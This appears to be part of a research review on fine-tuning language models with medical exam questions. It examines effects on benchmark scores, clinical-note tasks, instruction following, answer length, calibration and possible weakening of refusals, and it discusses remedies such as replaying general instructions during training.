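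*Doctor Sun* (Xue, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested four ratios of general to medical data in a model that answers questions about medical images. Each mixture had 60,000 medical examples, plus general examples equal to 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of that number. In the runs that had also used general data in an earlier stage, the score on a general image test rose from 25.7 to 46.7, 47.3 and 52.6. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions went from 47.1% to 50.3%, 53.7% and 51.2% for pathology images, and from 47.1% to 55.4%, 49.4% and 49.8% for radiology images. The medical scores show some benefit from adding general data, but no consistent best amount. The total amount of training also doubled between the smallest and largest mixtures, which could account for some of the improvement.

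The order of training may also matter. Xue and colleagues trained the language part of their model in two stages, starting with about 300,000 medical examples. The second stage had 250,000 examples, 80% of them general, yet it raised the score on a Chinese medical benchmark from 37.1% to 41.5%. They didn't try a second stage of purely medical data, so the gain may come from longer training.

Mixtures with the same ratio can also produce very different results. *InstructReplay* (2026) compares ways of adding general instructions while teaching a model new facts, using one general sequence for each sequence of new facts. Scores on general tests fell by 7.5 points when the general answers came from an existing dataset, and by 2.4 points when the starting model had produced them itself. The model learned the new facts almost equally well in both cases. Without any general data, scores on general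 tests fell by about 28 points.

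## Does training on exam questions help on tasks that are not exams?

Training on exam questions sometimes helps on other tasks. Models tuned partly on exam questions tend to give fuller answers to patients' questions, and some handle clinical notes better than their starting models. But the advantage on notes mostly disappears once both the tuned and starting models are trained on the task, and on one set of real cases the exam-trained models did far worse than their starting models. Developers also rarely train on exam questions alone, so even a clear gain is hard to attribute to the exam questions.

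### Knowledge, format and style

A model that improves after medical tuning may have learned medical facts, or it may instead have learned the format of the test, such as ending with a letter that the scoring program can read. It may also have picked up its teacher's style, such as listing warning signs and explaining when to seek help. New knowledge should help with many medical tasks, but learning a format helps only with tasks laid out the same way.

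Practice with the exam format does little to help a model without medical knowledge answer medical questions. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to pick out medical tokens for removal from web text, then pretrained models on the filtered text. They tuned the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from several fields. These models scored around chance on MedQA and MedMCQA, but did about as well on biology and other non-medical questions as a model pretrained on the unfiltered text.

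This seems to conflict with the models' good scores on questions about the Glianorex, the invented organ, but most of those models were far larger and had learned a lot of real medicine that they could apply by analogy. A model with 1.8 billion parameters may also be too weak to use clues in the answer options.

Format matters much more when a model can answer a question correctly but doesn't state the answer in the expected way. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if a program could find a letter after the word "Answer". The general-purpose model OLMo-2-32B gave no readable letter on 9.8% of PubMedQA questions before it was tuned on the MeditronFO medical corpus, and gave one on every question afterward.

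A model's score is the share of its answers that are readable multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. OLMo's PubMedQA score rose from 71.0% to 76.9% as the readable share rose from 90.2% to about 100%, but its accuracy on readable answers fell from 78.7% (71.0/0.902) to 76.9%. The whole gain could therefore have come from more answers being readable. On MedQA, the score rose by 6.5 points, but accuracy on readable answers rose by only about 2.6 points.

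EuroLLM-22B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test that is mostly not medical, also rose after medical tuning, from 31.8% to 48.0%, because more of its answers were readable. The share of unreadable answers fell from 40.7% to 2.0%, while accuracy on the readable ones fell from about 54% to 49%, so the higher score is not good evidence of a gain in general knowledge.

Answer format doesn't explain every gain. When the team scored the answers with a more lenient program that accepts other ways of stating them, OLMo's average gain on four medical multiple-choice tests fell from 4.9 points to 1.7. The gain for Apertus-70B, another general-purpose model, fell only from 5.3 to 4.9.

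Med-PaLM is the clearest early example of a change in style. Clinicians much preferred its long answers to Flan-PaLM's, and its 40 training examples were too few to add much medical knowledge.

### Ten medical models and their starting models

Comparing a medical model with the model it was tuned from shows what the tuning did, but developers have often compared it with unrelated models instead. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* for seven medical language models on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and medical subjects from MMLU. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) extended the study to ten models in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* and added eight tasks based on clinical notes.

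For each model, the team tried 110 prompts, combining 11 layouts with 10 sets of worked examples, and kept the one that did best on validation questions. To compare two models, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and calculated the difference in accuracy each time. They counted a win or a loss only if the middle 95% of these differences excluded zero, and a tie otherwise.

The choice of prompt could reverse a result. With three worked examples and a prompt chosen separately for each model, Clinical Camel beat its starting model, Llama-2-70B, on none of 11 question sets and lost on four. When both models used the prompt that suited Clinical Camel, it won on six and lost on none. For one of these question sets, the two models' best prompt layouts differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash signs marked the headings.

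On exam-style and research questions, the medical models mostly failed to beat their starting models. With three worked examples, they won 11 of 89 comparisons, tied 44 and lost 34. Without examples, they won 8 and lost 31. Many of these losses were due to the format of the answers. When Jeong and colleagues restricted answers to the option letters, the medical models won 15 of the 89 no-example comparisons and lost 13.

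The results changed when the team fine-tuned both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions. The medical models then won 14 of 26 comparisons on exam-style and research questions and lost none, although their average gain was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, they won 5 of 75 comparisons, tied 68 and lost 2.

These totals are weak evidence about exam questions as training data, because most of the medical models were trained mainly on research articles. Only Clinical Camel and three versions of Med42 are known to have trained on exam questions. For that reason, the team excluded Med42 from the exam comparisons and Clinical Camel from those on MedQA. These four models' results on clinical notes are more useful here.

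### Exam-trained models on clinical notes

In four of the eight note tasks, the model decides whether a patient's record shows asthma, coronary artery disease, diabetes or obesity. In two others it says what an abbreviation in a note stands for, in one it decides whether a statement follows from a note, and in one it answers questions about discharge summaries. The table gives the wins, ties and losses of the four exam-trained models against the models they were trained from. Only three of the tasks have notes short enough to fit in a prompt with three worked examples.

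| Medical model | Starting model | No examples | Three examples | After fine-tuning on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v1-70B | Llama-2-70B | 6 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
| Clinical Camel-70B | Llama-2-70B | 7 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 8 / 0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1 / 5 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 5 / 0 |
| Med42-v2-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 / 4 / 1 | 2 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 6 / 1 |

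Without examples, these four models won 17 of 32 comparisons and lost 3. The other six medical models won 4 of 43 and lost 24. So something in the exam-trained models' training helped with clinical notes, at least compared with training mainly on research articles.

Much of the gain probably came from practice at following instructions. Med42-v1 and Clinical Camel account for 13 of the 17 wins, and their starting model, Llama-2-70B, had no instruction tuning. Jeong and colleagues warn that the starting model's low scores may exaggerate the gains. The two Med42-v2 versions started from models that could already follow instructions, and they won four comparisons against those models, tied nine and lost three.

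Worked examples show a model what kind of response to give, which partly makes up for a lack of instruction tuning. Without examples, Clinical Camel beat its starting model on seven of the eight tasks, including at least two of the three with short notes. With examples, it beat the starting model on none of those three and did worse on two. Med42-v1, which was built from the same starting model, still beat it on two of the three with examples, so its advantage went beyond giving the right kind of response.

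Even that advantage disappeared after fine-tuning. Both medical versions of Llama-2-70B had led the original model by 20 points or more on the four tasks about a patient's diseases, but fine-tuning on fewer than 460 notes per task brought it level with them. A hospital with a few hundred labelled notes for its task may therefore gain little from starting with an exam-trained model. This fits the experiments with didactic and patient-based mixtures, in which tasks on hospital records improved most with training on hospital records.

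The discharge summary task has only 105 test questions, so two models could easily count as tied even if one is several points better. Med42-v2-70B won three of the eight tasks after fine-tuning. But all four models also trained on other material, such as general conversations and research articles, so the study can't separate the effect of the exam questions from that of the rest.

### Newer medical models

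Medical versions do better in a more recent comparison. Warner and colleagues tested six medical models on 19 benchmarks with automatic scoring, and left out older medical models as badly outdated. They combined the results into a win rate, which compares each model with the others across all the benchmarks. (A rise of 0.04 in this measure is not a rise of four percentage points in accuracy.)

| Medical model | Win rate | Starting or closest general model | Win rate |
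|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma-4B 1.5 | 0.376 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Five of the six medical models score higher than the models they are compared with, though two of these results are doubtful. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and Qwen2.5-32B is not, so the gain may come from the reasoning training rather than the medical data. A newer general-purpose reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, slightly outscored Baichuan-M2. For AntAngelMed, the paper also gives a second pair of scores, 0.489 and 0.487, which would make the result nearly a tie.

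The two studies differ partly in method. Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark for all models and compared the win rates without significance tests. In the older study, both practices made medical models look better than they were. But Warner and colleagues' scoring program accepts an answer as a letter, the text of the option or both, so fewer of the differences should come from answer format.

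The training has changed too. Most of the older medical models were trained further on text, whereas training on questions and answers seems to matter more for the newer ones. Google has not published MedGemma's training data, but it presumably included exam-style questions, because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues took their method of modelling new questions on old ones from MedGemma's technical report.

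A second set of measurements confirms MedGemma's gain on exams. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B beat its starting model, Gemma-3-27B, by 10.5 points on MedQA, 9.2 on MedMCQA and 8.3 on the harder MedXpertQA. Hardly any of either model's answers were unreadable. The gain did not carry over to HealthBench, where MedGemma scored 54.8% and Gemma 55.4%.

The two Baichuan models show that medical training can also help more with open answers than with exams. On the open-ended benchmarks, which other language models grade, Baichuan-M3 had a win rate of 0.568, compared with 0.516 for Qwen3-235B, although Qwen3-235B was slightly ahead on the automatically scored benchmarks. Baichuan-M2 also beat Qwen3-30B on the open-ended benchmarks, by 0.476 to 0.413.

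### Diagnosing liver and pancreas patients

The worst results for exam-trained models come from *ClinBench-HPB* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a test on diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. It has 3,535 multiple-choice questions and 337 real cases, collected from journals, case-sharing websites and a hospital. A case includes the patient's history, laboratory results and imaging reports, and the model has to name all the diagnoses without a list of options.

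HuatuoGPT-o1, one of the medical models tested, was trained on material from MedQA and MedMCQA. It comes in four sizes, each built on a different general-purpose model. Each cell in the table gives the general-purpose model's score, then HuatuoGPT-o1's. A case counts as correct only if the model names every diagnosis.

| Starting model | English multiple-choice questions | Website cases | Hospital cases |
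|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% / 82.9% | 43.9% / 25.3% | 10.5% / 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% / 83.9% | 45.8% / 15.9% | 12.0% / 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.9% / 87.2% | 50.9% / 25.6% | 10.0% / 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.7% / 86.3% | 47.5% / 26.3% | 17.0% / 4.0% |

Medical training barely changed scores on the English multiple-choice questions but lowered scores on website cases by 19 to 30 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to the training questions. The models may simply have learned to settle on one answer, because an exam question has only one correct answer.

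The journal cases support this explanation. They have 1.5 correct answers each on average, compared with 3.7 for the website cases and 7.9 for the hospital cases. On the journal cases, the two larger versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 scored slightly higher than their starting models, and the two smaller versions scored slightly lower. The large losses occurred only on cases where the model had to list several diseases.

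Requiring the model to name every diagnosis also makes the losses look larger. On the website cases, the 70-billion-parameter version's score on that measure fell by about half, from 50.9% to 25.6%, while the share of individual diseases it named fell by about a quarter, from 80.7% to 60.5%. Neither measure penalises wrong diagnoses, so both favour a model that lists many possibilities over one that names only a few.

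Training on exam questions may not be the main cause of the lower scores. Li and colleagues also tested Llama models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, without any medical data. On the website cases, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%, about 17 points below Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 25 points below for HuatuoGPT-o1. So roughly two-thirds of the loss also occurred in a model that was not trained on exam questions, perhaps because the mathematics and programming problems it learned from also have single answers.

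Language is another possible cause, since the website and hospital cases are in Chinese. The two Llama-based versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 also did worse than their starting models on Chinese multiple-choice questions. But the two Qwen-based versions did better on those questions and still lost about 20 points on the website cases.

### What the MeditronFO corpus did to six models

The MeditronFO project is a better test of exam questions as training data, because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained six models on the same published corpus and then repeated the training with parts of the corpus removed. Besides the multiple-choice tests and HealthBench, they tested on 516 difficult clinician-written cases. Three language models judged the tuned model's answer to each case against the starting model's.

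Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The preference score is the percentage of cases the tuned model won plus half the percentage it tied, so 50% means the two models did equally well.

The judges are about as reliable as a single clinician. On 1,325 pairs of answers reviewed by at least two clinicians, the best judge agreed with the clinicians' most common verdict 61.6% of the time, while an individual clinician agreed with the others 58.0% of the time. But only three of those pairs included an answer from a MeditronFO model, so this is indirect evidence about how clinicians would rate the new models.

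| Starting model | Multiple-choice average | HealthBench | Preference for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 50.6% → 55.9% | 39.4% → 49.3% | 89.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 52.1% → 57.0% | 26.6% → 41.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.7% → 59.3% | 55.4% → 56.2% | 71.0% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 53.0% → 53.2% | 39.9% → 43.5% | 59.2% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 44.6% → 44.4% | 18.7% → 34.0% | 50.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 46.5% → 49.8% | 26.0% → 42.1% | 74.2% |

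All six models improved on HealthBench, and the ones that started lowest improved the most. But the HealthBench gains don't follow the multiple-choice gains. EuroLLM-9B gained 15 points on HealthBench and nothing on the multiple-choice tests (or 1.7 points with the lenient scoring program), while MedGemma gained more on the multiple-choice tests than on HealthBench. If both scores mainly reflected medical knowledge, they should have risen together.

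A large gain on HealthBench doesn't always mean better answers. EuroLLM-9B made such a gain after tuning, but the three judges were evenly split overall between the tuned version and the starting model, and one of them clearly preferred the starting model.

The pattern of gains on HealthBench suggests a change in style more than in knowledge. For the four models that gained most, completeness scores rose by 19 to 32 points and accuracy scores by 4 to 7. Fuller answers meet more of the physicians' criteria, and some of the added content is valuable. Scores on conversations about emergency referrals rose by 20 to 25 points, among the largest gains. But the answers also became longer, and correcting for length removes about half of Apertus-70B's gain.

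The teacher's own score is a useful reference point. By the same grading, gpt-oss-120b scored 59.9% on HealthBench. Apertus-70B started 20.5 points below it and closed almost half of the gap. So did OLMo-2-32B and Apertus-8B, which started more than 30 points below. This is what one would expect if the models were learning to answer like their teacher. (The team used a more lenient grader than OpenAI's, so these scores are not comparable with published ones.)

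### Which part of the corpus produced the gain?

The table shows how Apertus-70B performed when Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues left out one or more of the corpus's four parts. MedQA and MedMCQA belong to the pool of public questions. The preference scores come from a single judge, so the last one is 89.1% rather than 89.7%.

| Training data | Training steps | Multiple-choice average | HealthBench | Preference over starting model |
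|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 50.6% | 39.4% | – |
| Public questions only | 163 | 54.1% | 49.1% | 84.6% |
| All except public questions | 560 | 52.5% | 46.4% | 88.1% |
| All except questions modelled on them | 402 | 54.9% | 48.8% | 89.5% |
| All except guideline questions | 604 | 55.2% | 49.4% | 87.7% |
| All except new clinical cases | 603 | 55.7% | 48.3% | 88.1% |
| Everything | 725 | 55.9% | 49.3% | 89.1% |

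Training on the public questions alone produced nearly the whole HealthBench gain in less than a quarter of the training steps. Leaving them out lowered the score by 2.9 points, more than removing any other part did. A second training run on the full corpus scored 49.5%, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the drop.

The shorter training does not explain the drop either. Leaving out the questions modelled on the pool shortened the training even more, to 402 steps, but lowered the HealthBench score by only about half a point.

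This is weaker evidence that exam questions prepare a model for open conversation than it first appears, because the model trained on more than questions and answer letters. Each training step covered up to 64 × 8,192, or about 524,000, tokens, so 163 steps covered up to about 85 million, or roughly 440 for each of the 195,538 examples. Most of the pool comes from MedMCQA, whose questions average 13 tokens, so most of a typical example must be the teacher's answer.

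The model therefore had almost 200,000 examples of gpt-oss-120b explaining a medical problem. Without the public questions, it still had about 338,000 examples on other questions, and it kept about 70% of the HealthBench gain. The smaller Apertus-8B kept about 90%. These training sets have gpt-oss-120b's answers in common, so those answers probably account for most of the improvement.

The choice of teacher seems to matter less. When Qwen3.8-27B answered the questions instead, Apertus-70B scored 50.6% on HealthBench, about a point higher than with gpt-oss-120b. Both teachers write long, detailed answers, so that shared style could still affect the score.

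The pool also contains questions that are not from exams. Removing test questions and malformed items left 211,958 public questions, of which 194,496 were multiple-choice and 17,462 were open-ended. Many of the open-ended questions came from members of the public looking for health information, as in HealthBench. The open-ended questions make up about 9% of the final pool. Med-PaLM's tuning used only 40 examples of this kind, so 17,462 could have a large effect.

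The preference scores appear to depend more on other parts of the corpus. Training on the public questions alone gave 84.6%, significantly less than the 89.1% for the full corpus, whereas leaving them out made no clear difference. For Apertus-8B, the gap was wider, at 65.7% and 75.3%, and the new clinical cases were the only part whose removal on its own clearly lowered the score. The teacher had modelled those cases on others from the platform that supplied the 516 test cases, so familiarity with the format may have helped here too. Removing them did not have this effect on the larger model.

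Two more training runs would help to separate these possibilities. One would use the exam questions with only the answer letter as the target, which would show what the questions contribute without the teacher's explanations. The other would use the same teacher's answers to non-medical questions, at similar length. If this second run raised HealthBench scores about as much as the original training did, the gain would come mostly from style.

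### Why Gemma-3-27B gained so little

Gemma-3-27B was trained on the same data as Apertus-70B, but its multiple-choice average and HealthBench score each rose by less than a point. It had less to learn from this teacher because its HealthBench score was already within five points of the teacher's and its answers were already long, at about 4,700 characters compared with 3,250 for Apertus-70B.

The team also trained Gemma-3 at a tenth of Apertus-70B's learning rate because Gemma-3 is sensitive to training settings. The learning rate controls how far each step changes the model's parameters. Two passes through the data instead of one would have made up for only part of this difference, so Gemma-3's small gains may reflect light training as well as a strong starting point.

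Google's medical tuning of Gemma-3-27B, released as MedGemma, raised the model's multiple-choice average by 7.3 points, so the original still had room to improve on exam questions. But neither Google's tuning nor MeditronFO's changed its HealthBench score much. Judges comparing answers to difficult cases nevertheless preferred both medical versions to the original, MedGemma in about 65% of comparisons and the MeditronFO version in 71%. They apparently responded to something in the answers that the HealthBench score did not reflect. They also preferred the MeditronFO version to MedGemma in 57.1% of comparisons, although it scored nine points lower on MedQA.

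## What does training on exam questions make worse?

Models tuned on large sets of exam questions often get worse at following explicit instructions and tend to give longer answers. Researchers have measured both effects, and both seem to come at least partly from the target responses rather than the questions. There is also some evidence that tuning makes a model's reasoning less factual. Exam questions may also make a model overconfident, less likely to notice missing information or more willing to help with dangerous requests, but this is mostly conjecture.

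### Following instructions

IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. Its 541 prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase letters. Under the strict measure, a response passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt. A hospital needs a model to do this when it wants a summary of under 200 words, or a list of drugs and nothing else.

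Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran IFEval on their six models before and after tuning them on the MeditronFO corpus. The table also shows how long the models' HealthBench answers were and what the scores were after a correction for length.

| Starting model | IFEval | Average HealthBench answer (characters) | HealthBench score, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 63.4% → 42.9% | 3,250 → 5,061 | 35.7% → 40.3% |
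| OLMo-2-32B | 69.3% → 71.9% | 1,410 → 3,440 | 28.3% → 37.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.7% → 54.7% | 4,749 → 5,509 | 47.3% → 45.9% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 71.2% → 65.6% | 2,233 → 4,534 | 39.3% → 36.0% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.2% → 41.6% | 1,142 → 3,651 | 21.2% → 29.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 70.1% → 38.6% | 1,644 → 5,023 | 27.0% → 33.2% |

Four of the six models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The two Apertus models also lost about 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

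A model can improve at exams without losing much of its ability to follow instructions. MedGemma-27B, Google's medical version of Gemma-3-27B, gained far more on exam questions than the MeditronFO version did, yet it scored 73.4% on IFEval, close to the original's 74.7%. MedGemma's training data is unpublished, so it is unclear what prevented a larger drop.

The MeditronFO results also don't show that exam questions in particular caused the loss. The team gave no IFEval scores for the runs that left out parts of the corpus. The whole corpus is medical, so any narrow training set might have caused the same loss.

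### Why narrow tuning has this effect

*InstructReplay* shows a similar loss of instruction-following ability after training on plain facts rather than exam questions. The researchers tuned three small models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs from recent biomedical articles or technical documents on energy and engineering. IFEval scores fell by 45 points on average. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3-3B answered 21 percentage points more of the new questions correctly, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%.

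Tuning made the models' responses much shorter but removed little of their knowledge. The target responses in the training data averaged about 30 tokens, while the starting models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After tuning, the typical response to an IFEval prompt fell from 190 words to 20. Tuning barely changed MMLU scores when the researchers looked at the probability of each answer option instead of having the models write a response.

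One prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The starting model wrote a suitable letter of 155 words. The tuned version wrote a single sentence that barely resembled a letter and failed the lowercase requirement because it began with a capital. Short responses also fail requirements unrelated to length. The pass rate fell by 11 points for requirements about length and by at least 55 points for requirements about structure or specific content.

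*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes the same shortening outside medicine. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B's average response to IFEval prompts fell from 1,721 characters to 572. If short target responses are the cause, training on only the answer letters to exam questions would probably do more damage than training on explanations.

Shorter answers can't easily explain the MeditronFO losses, because those models' HealthBench answers got longer. *InstructReplay* also found more failures among responses that were much longer than the starting model's. But the six MeditronFO models show no clear link between added length and lost instruction following. OLMo's answers more than doubled in length and its IFEval score rose slightly, while Gemma's grew by only 16% and its score fell by 20 points. The models may instead have learned the teacher's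 layout and used it even when the user asked for a different one, although nobody has tested this.

Some medical models ignore instructions for other reasons. Hariprasad found that Meditron-7B gave no readable answer to 99% of PubMedQA questions, but that model had only been further pretrained on medical text. It had never been instruction-tuned, so it had no instruction tuning for medical training to undo. Warner and colleagues noticed that medically tuned models ignored formatting instructions more often than others, but they noticed the same of small models and gave no counts.

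Tests of knowledge can easily miss this kind of damage. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports no serious forgetting in German clinical models on five general benchmarks, and small improvements in several cases. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense, but not instruction following.

### The same questions with another teacher's answers

The best evidence that the target responses are partly responsible for the decline comes from the second MeditronFO teacher, Qwen3.8-27B. When trained on its answers rather than the first teacher's, with nearly the same questions, Apertus-70B scored 49.7% on IFEval instead of 42.9%, and Apertus-8B scored 49.5% instead of 38.6%. Repeating the 70B training gave 49.4% and 41.4%, so the gap is not just chance variation between runs.

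Changing the teacher recovered about a third of the loss. The rest could come from the questions or from something the two teachers' answers share, since both sets consist entirely of medical explanations. However, the larger model scored 6.4 points lower on PubMedQA after training on Qwen's answers.

*InstructReplay* compares training on the original target answers with training on versions that the starting model first rewrote in its own words. Rewriting reduced the average loss on five general tests from 28.1 points to 11.5, but it also reduced the gain on the new questions from 15.2 points to 12.7. A model seems to forget less when the target answers resemble what it would have written.

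### Longer answers

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues corrected HealthBench scores for answer length using a formula from OpenAI, which deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

After tuning, Apertus-70B's answers averaged 5,061 characters, 3,061 above the threshold. The deduction is 3,061/500 × 1.47 = 9.0 points, which lowers its score from 49.3% to 40.3%. Before tuning, its answers averaged 3,250 characters, so the deduction is 3.7 points and the adjusted score is 35.7%. The length adjustment therefore cuts its tuning gain from about 10 points to 4.6.

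Three other models also kept roughly half of their gains, but EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B scored lower than their starting models. EuroLLM-22B's answers grew by 2,301 characters, which lowered its score by 6.8 points and raised it by only 3.5. MedGemma's answers were shorter than Gemma's, and its adjusted score was 0.8 points higher.

The formula deducts as much for a useful warning as for padding, so a lower adjusted score doesn't prove that the answers got worse. There are more direct signs of harm. Scores on HealthBench's communication criteria fell for four of the six models. On 516 difficult clinical cases, 58 of EuroLLM-9B's answers were cut off at the length limit, while none of its starting model's were.

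Length also explains some of the judges' preference for the tuned models on those cases. One judge preferred the tuned version of Apertus-8B 75.3% of the time overall, but 59.5% when the two answers were similar in length. For EuroLLM-22B, the figure fell from 59.0% to 45.5%. The similar-length figures are rough because they are based on only 42 and 44 cases. Apertus-70B's advantage barely depended on length.

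Exam questions don't require long answers, so the growth in answer length almost certainly comes from the teacher model. Replacing the teacher with Qwen helped with instruction following but not with length, because Qwen's answers were even longer.

### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Training on questions that always have a keyed answer might seem bound to make a model overconfident, but the usual training loss works against this at first. Suppose D is correct for 70% of the questions that look alike to the model. If the model gives D a probability p, its average loss is

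−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

If a model's answers are correct 70% of the time and it gives each one a probability p of being correct, its expected log loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at p = 0.99. Overconfidence becomes more likely when the model sees the same questions many times during training, because it can memorise each answer and give it a probability near 1.

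In a distillation experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's confidence on MedQA became a better guide to whether it was right. This suggests that such training does not always harm calibration, at least on exam questions.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a language model judge whether the tuned or the starting model expressed more appropriate confidence in open-ended answers. The tuned version of Apertus-70B won 79.3% of these comparisons, counting ties as half, and three other tuned models also won more than half. EuroLLM-22B was level with its starting model, and EuroLLM-9B won only 38.2%. But the win rates for clinical soundness were almost the same, at 79.7% for Apertus-70B and 38.4% for EuroLLM-9B, so the judge may have favoured the better answer on every criterion. The comparison also covers only how confident an answer sounds, not how often it is right.

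### Missing information

Ordinary exam data contains no examples in which the target response is that the question can't be answered. Training on it therefore makes a model less likely to give that response when a question is missing necessary information.

MetaMedQA tests whether a model recognises such questions. It has 1,373 exam-style questions, each with four medical options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". For 277 questions, none of the medical options is correct. The right choice is "None of the above" for 115 of these and "I don't know or cannot answer" for the other 162. Those 162 include malformed questions and 100 questions about the Glianorex, the invented organ.

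Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave the test to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. It answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly and chose "None of the above" for 73.9% of the questions where that was right, but it chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the questions that can't be answered. It gave its chosen answers an average probability of 97.3%, while its overall accuracy was 82.7%. About three-quarters of its errors were on the 277 questions without a correct medical option, so much of its overconfidence came from not allowing for faulty questions.

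These results don't show that exam training caused the problem, because the test covers one model at one point in time and OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-6 Sol was trained on. The model may also be able to recognise unanswerable questions but not do so by default. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite earlier results in which GPT-4o chose "I don't know" on 3.7% of the unanswerable questions with an ordinary prompt and on 44% to 52% when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable.

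Small models also react somewhat to doubtful questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), three Qwen3 models that could abstain did so on 3% to 39% of medical exam questions and 12% to 40% of altered versions. This paper also does not compare a model before and after exam tuning. Running MetaMedQA on a model before and after such tuning would be a direct test.

In the MeditronFO results, however, asking for missing context was among the areas of HealthBench where the tuned models improved most, although most of their training questions were exam-style. The teacher's answers probably explain this as well. A long explanation that mentions what else a doctor would want to know can teach a model to ask for it, even if the explanation ends by choosing option D. So training on exam questions doesn't necessarily stop a model from asking for information, but the results don't show what effect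 the questions would have without those explanations.

### Invented facts

MedQA's missing photographs could encourage a model to make things up. According to *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, about 5.3% of MedQA's US questions refer to a photograph that the dataset doesn't include. If the same share applies to the 10,178 training questions, about 540 of them train a model to answer as if it had seen the photograph. A teacher's explanation might describe what the photograph supposedly shows.

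The same paper describes how several older models handled such questions. When asked about the woman embarrassed by her nails, GPT-4 replied that it couldn't decide without the photograph. GPT-3.5, Llama-70B and Mixtral guessed every time a picture was missing. These responses show that the models differ, but not that exam training is the reason.

Jiang and colleagues found that reasoning was less factual after distillation, which is the closest the evidence comes to linking invented facts to exam-style training. For narrow tuning in general, *InstructReplay* cites a 2024 study in which Gekhman and colleagues found that a model invents more once it has learned facts that were new to it. The effect could therefore be stronger for a model that started with little medical knowledge.

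The training data already contains some invented statements. The two language models that screened the MeditronFO corpus flagged them in 1% and 3.5% of the public questions, and in 8% and 14% of the questions written from guidelines. The screens are rough, but they suggest that the machine-written parts of the corpus are a bigger source of false statements than the original exam questions.

### Dangerous requests

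A model's refusals might weaken for the same reason as its instruction following. Medical exams contain no requests for help with a poisoning, so training on exam questions does nothing to maintain the model's earlier behaviour of refusing them. A medical model also has to discuss overdoses and toxic drugs for legitimate reasons, which could make it harder to decide which requests to refuse.

This remains conjecture for exam-tuned models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared the safety of their models' medical advice, which is a different matter. The judge rated the tuned version safer for four of the six models, about as safe for EuroLLM-22B, and less safe for EuroLLM-9B. Ties were common. The judge's agreement with clinicians was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though clinicians agreed with one another no better.

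The corpus contains some unsafe advice. The clinician who audited 60 items from an earlier version found an unsafe recommendation in four. A model that learns from such examples could give worse advice without becoming more willing to help poison someone.

### Remedies

The MeditronFO corpus contains no general instructions, so adding some is an obvious first step. *InstructReplay* does this in a way that directly penalises changes in behaviour. The starting model first answers 9,600 general instructions. Training then lowers

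L = L_new + 0.25 × L_replay,

where L_new is the ordinary loss on the new facts. L_replay compares the starting model's probabilities for the next token, p₀, with the tuned model's, p, at every position in the saved answers. At each position it is Σ p₀(v) ln(p₀(v)/p(v)), summed over all possible tokens v. This is zero if the two models agree, and grows as they drift apart.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the text used for this comparison. IFEval scores still fell by 43 points when the penalty was applied to the new factual answers, by 14 when it was applied to text that the starting model had produced without a prompt, and by about 3 when it was applied to the starting model's answers to general instructions. The models learned about as many new facts as with ordinary tuning. The penalty seems to protect mainly the behaviour that appears in the saved text, so a developer who wants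 a model to keep refusing dangerous requests would probably need to include such requests among the instructions.

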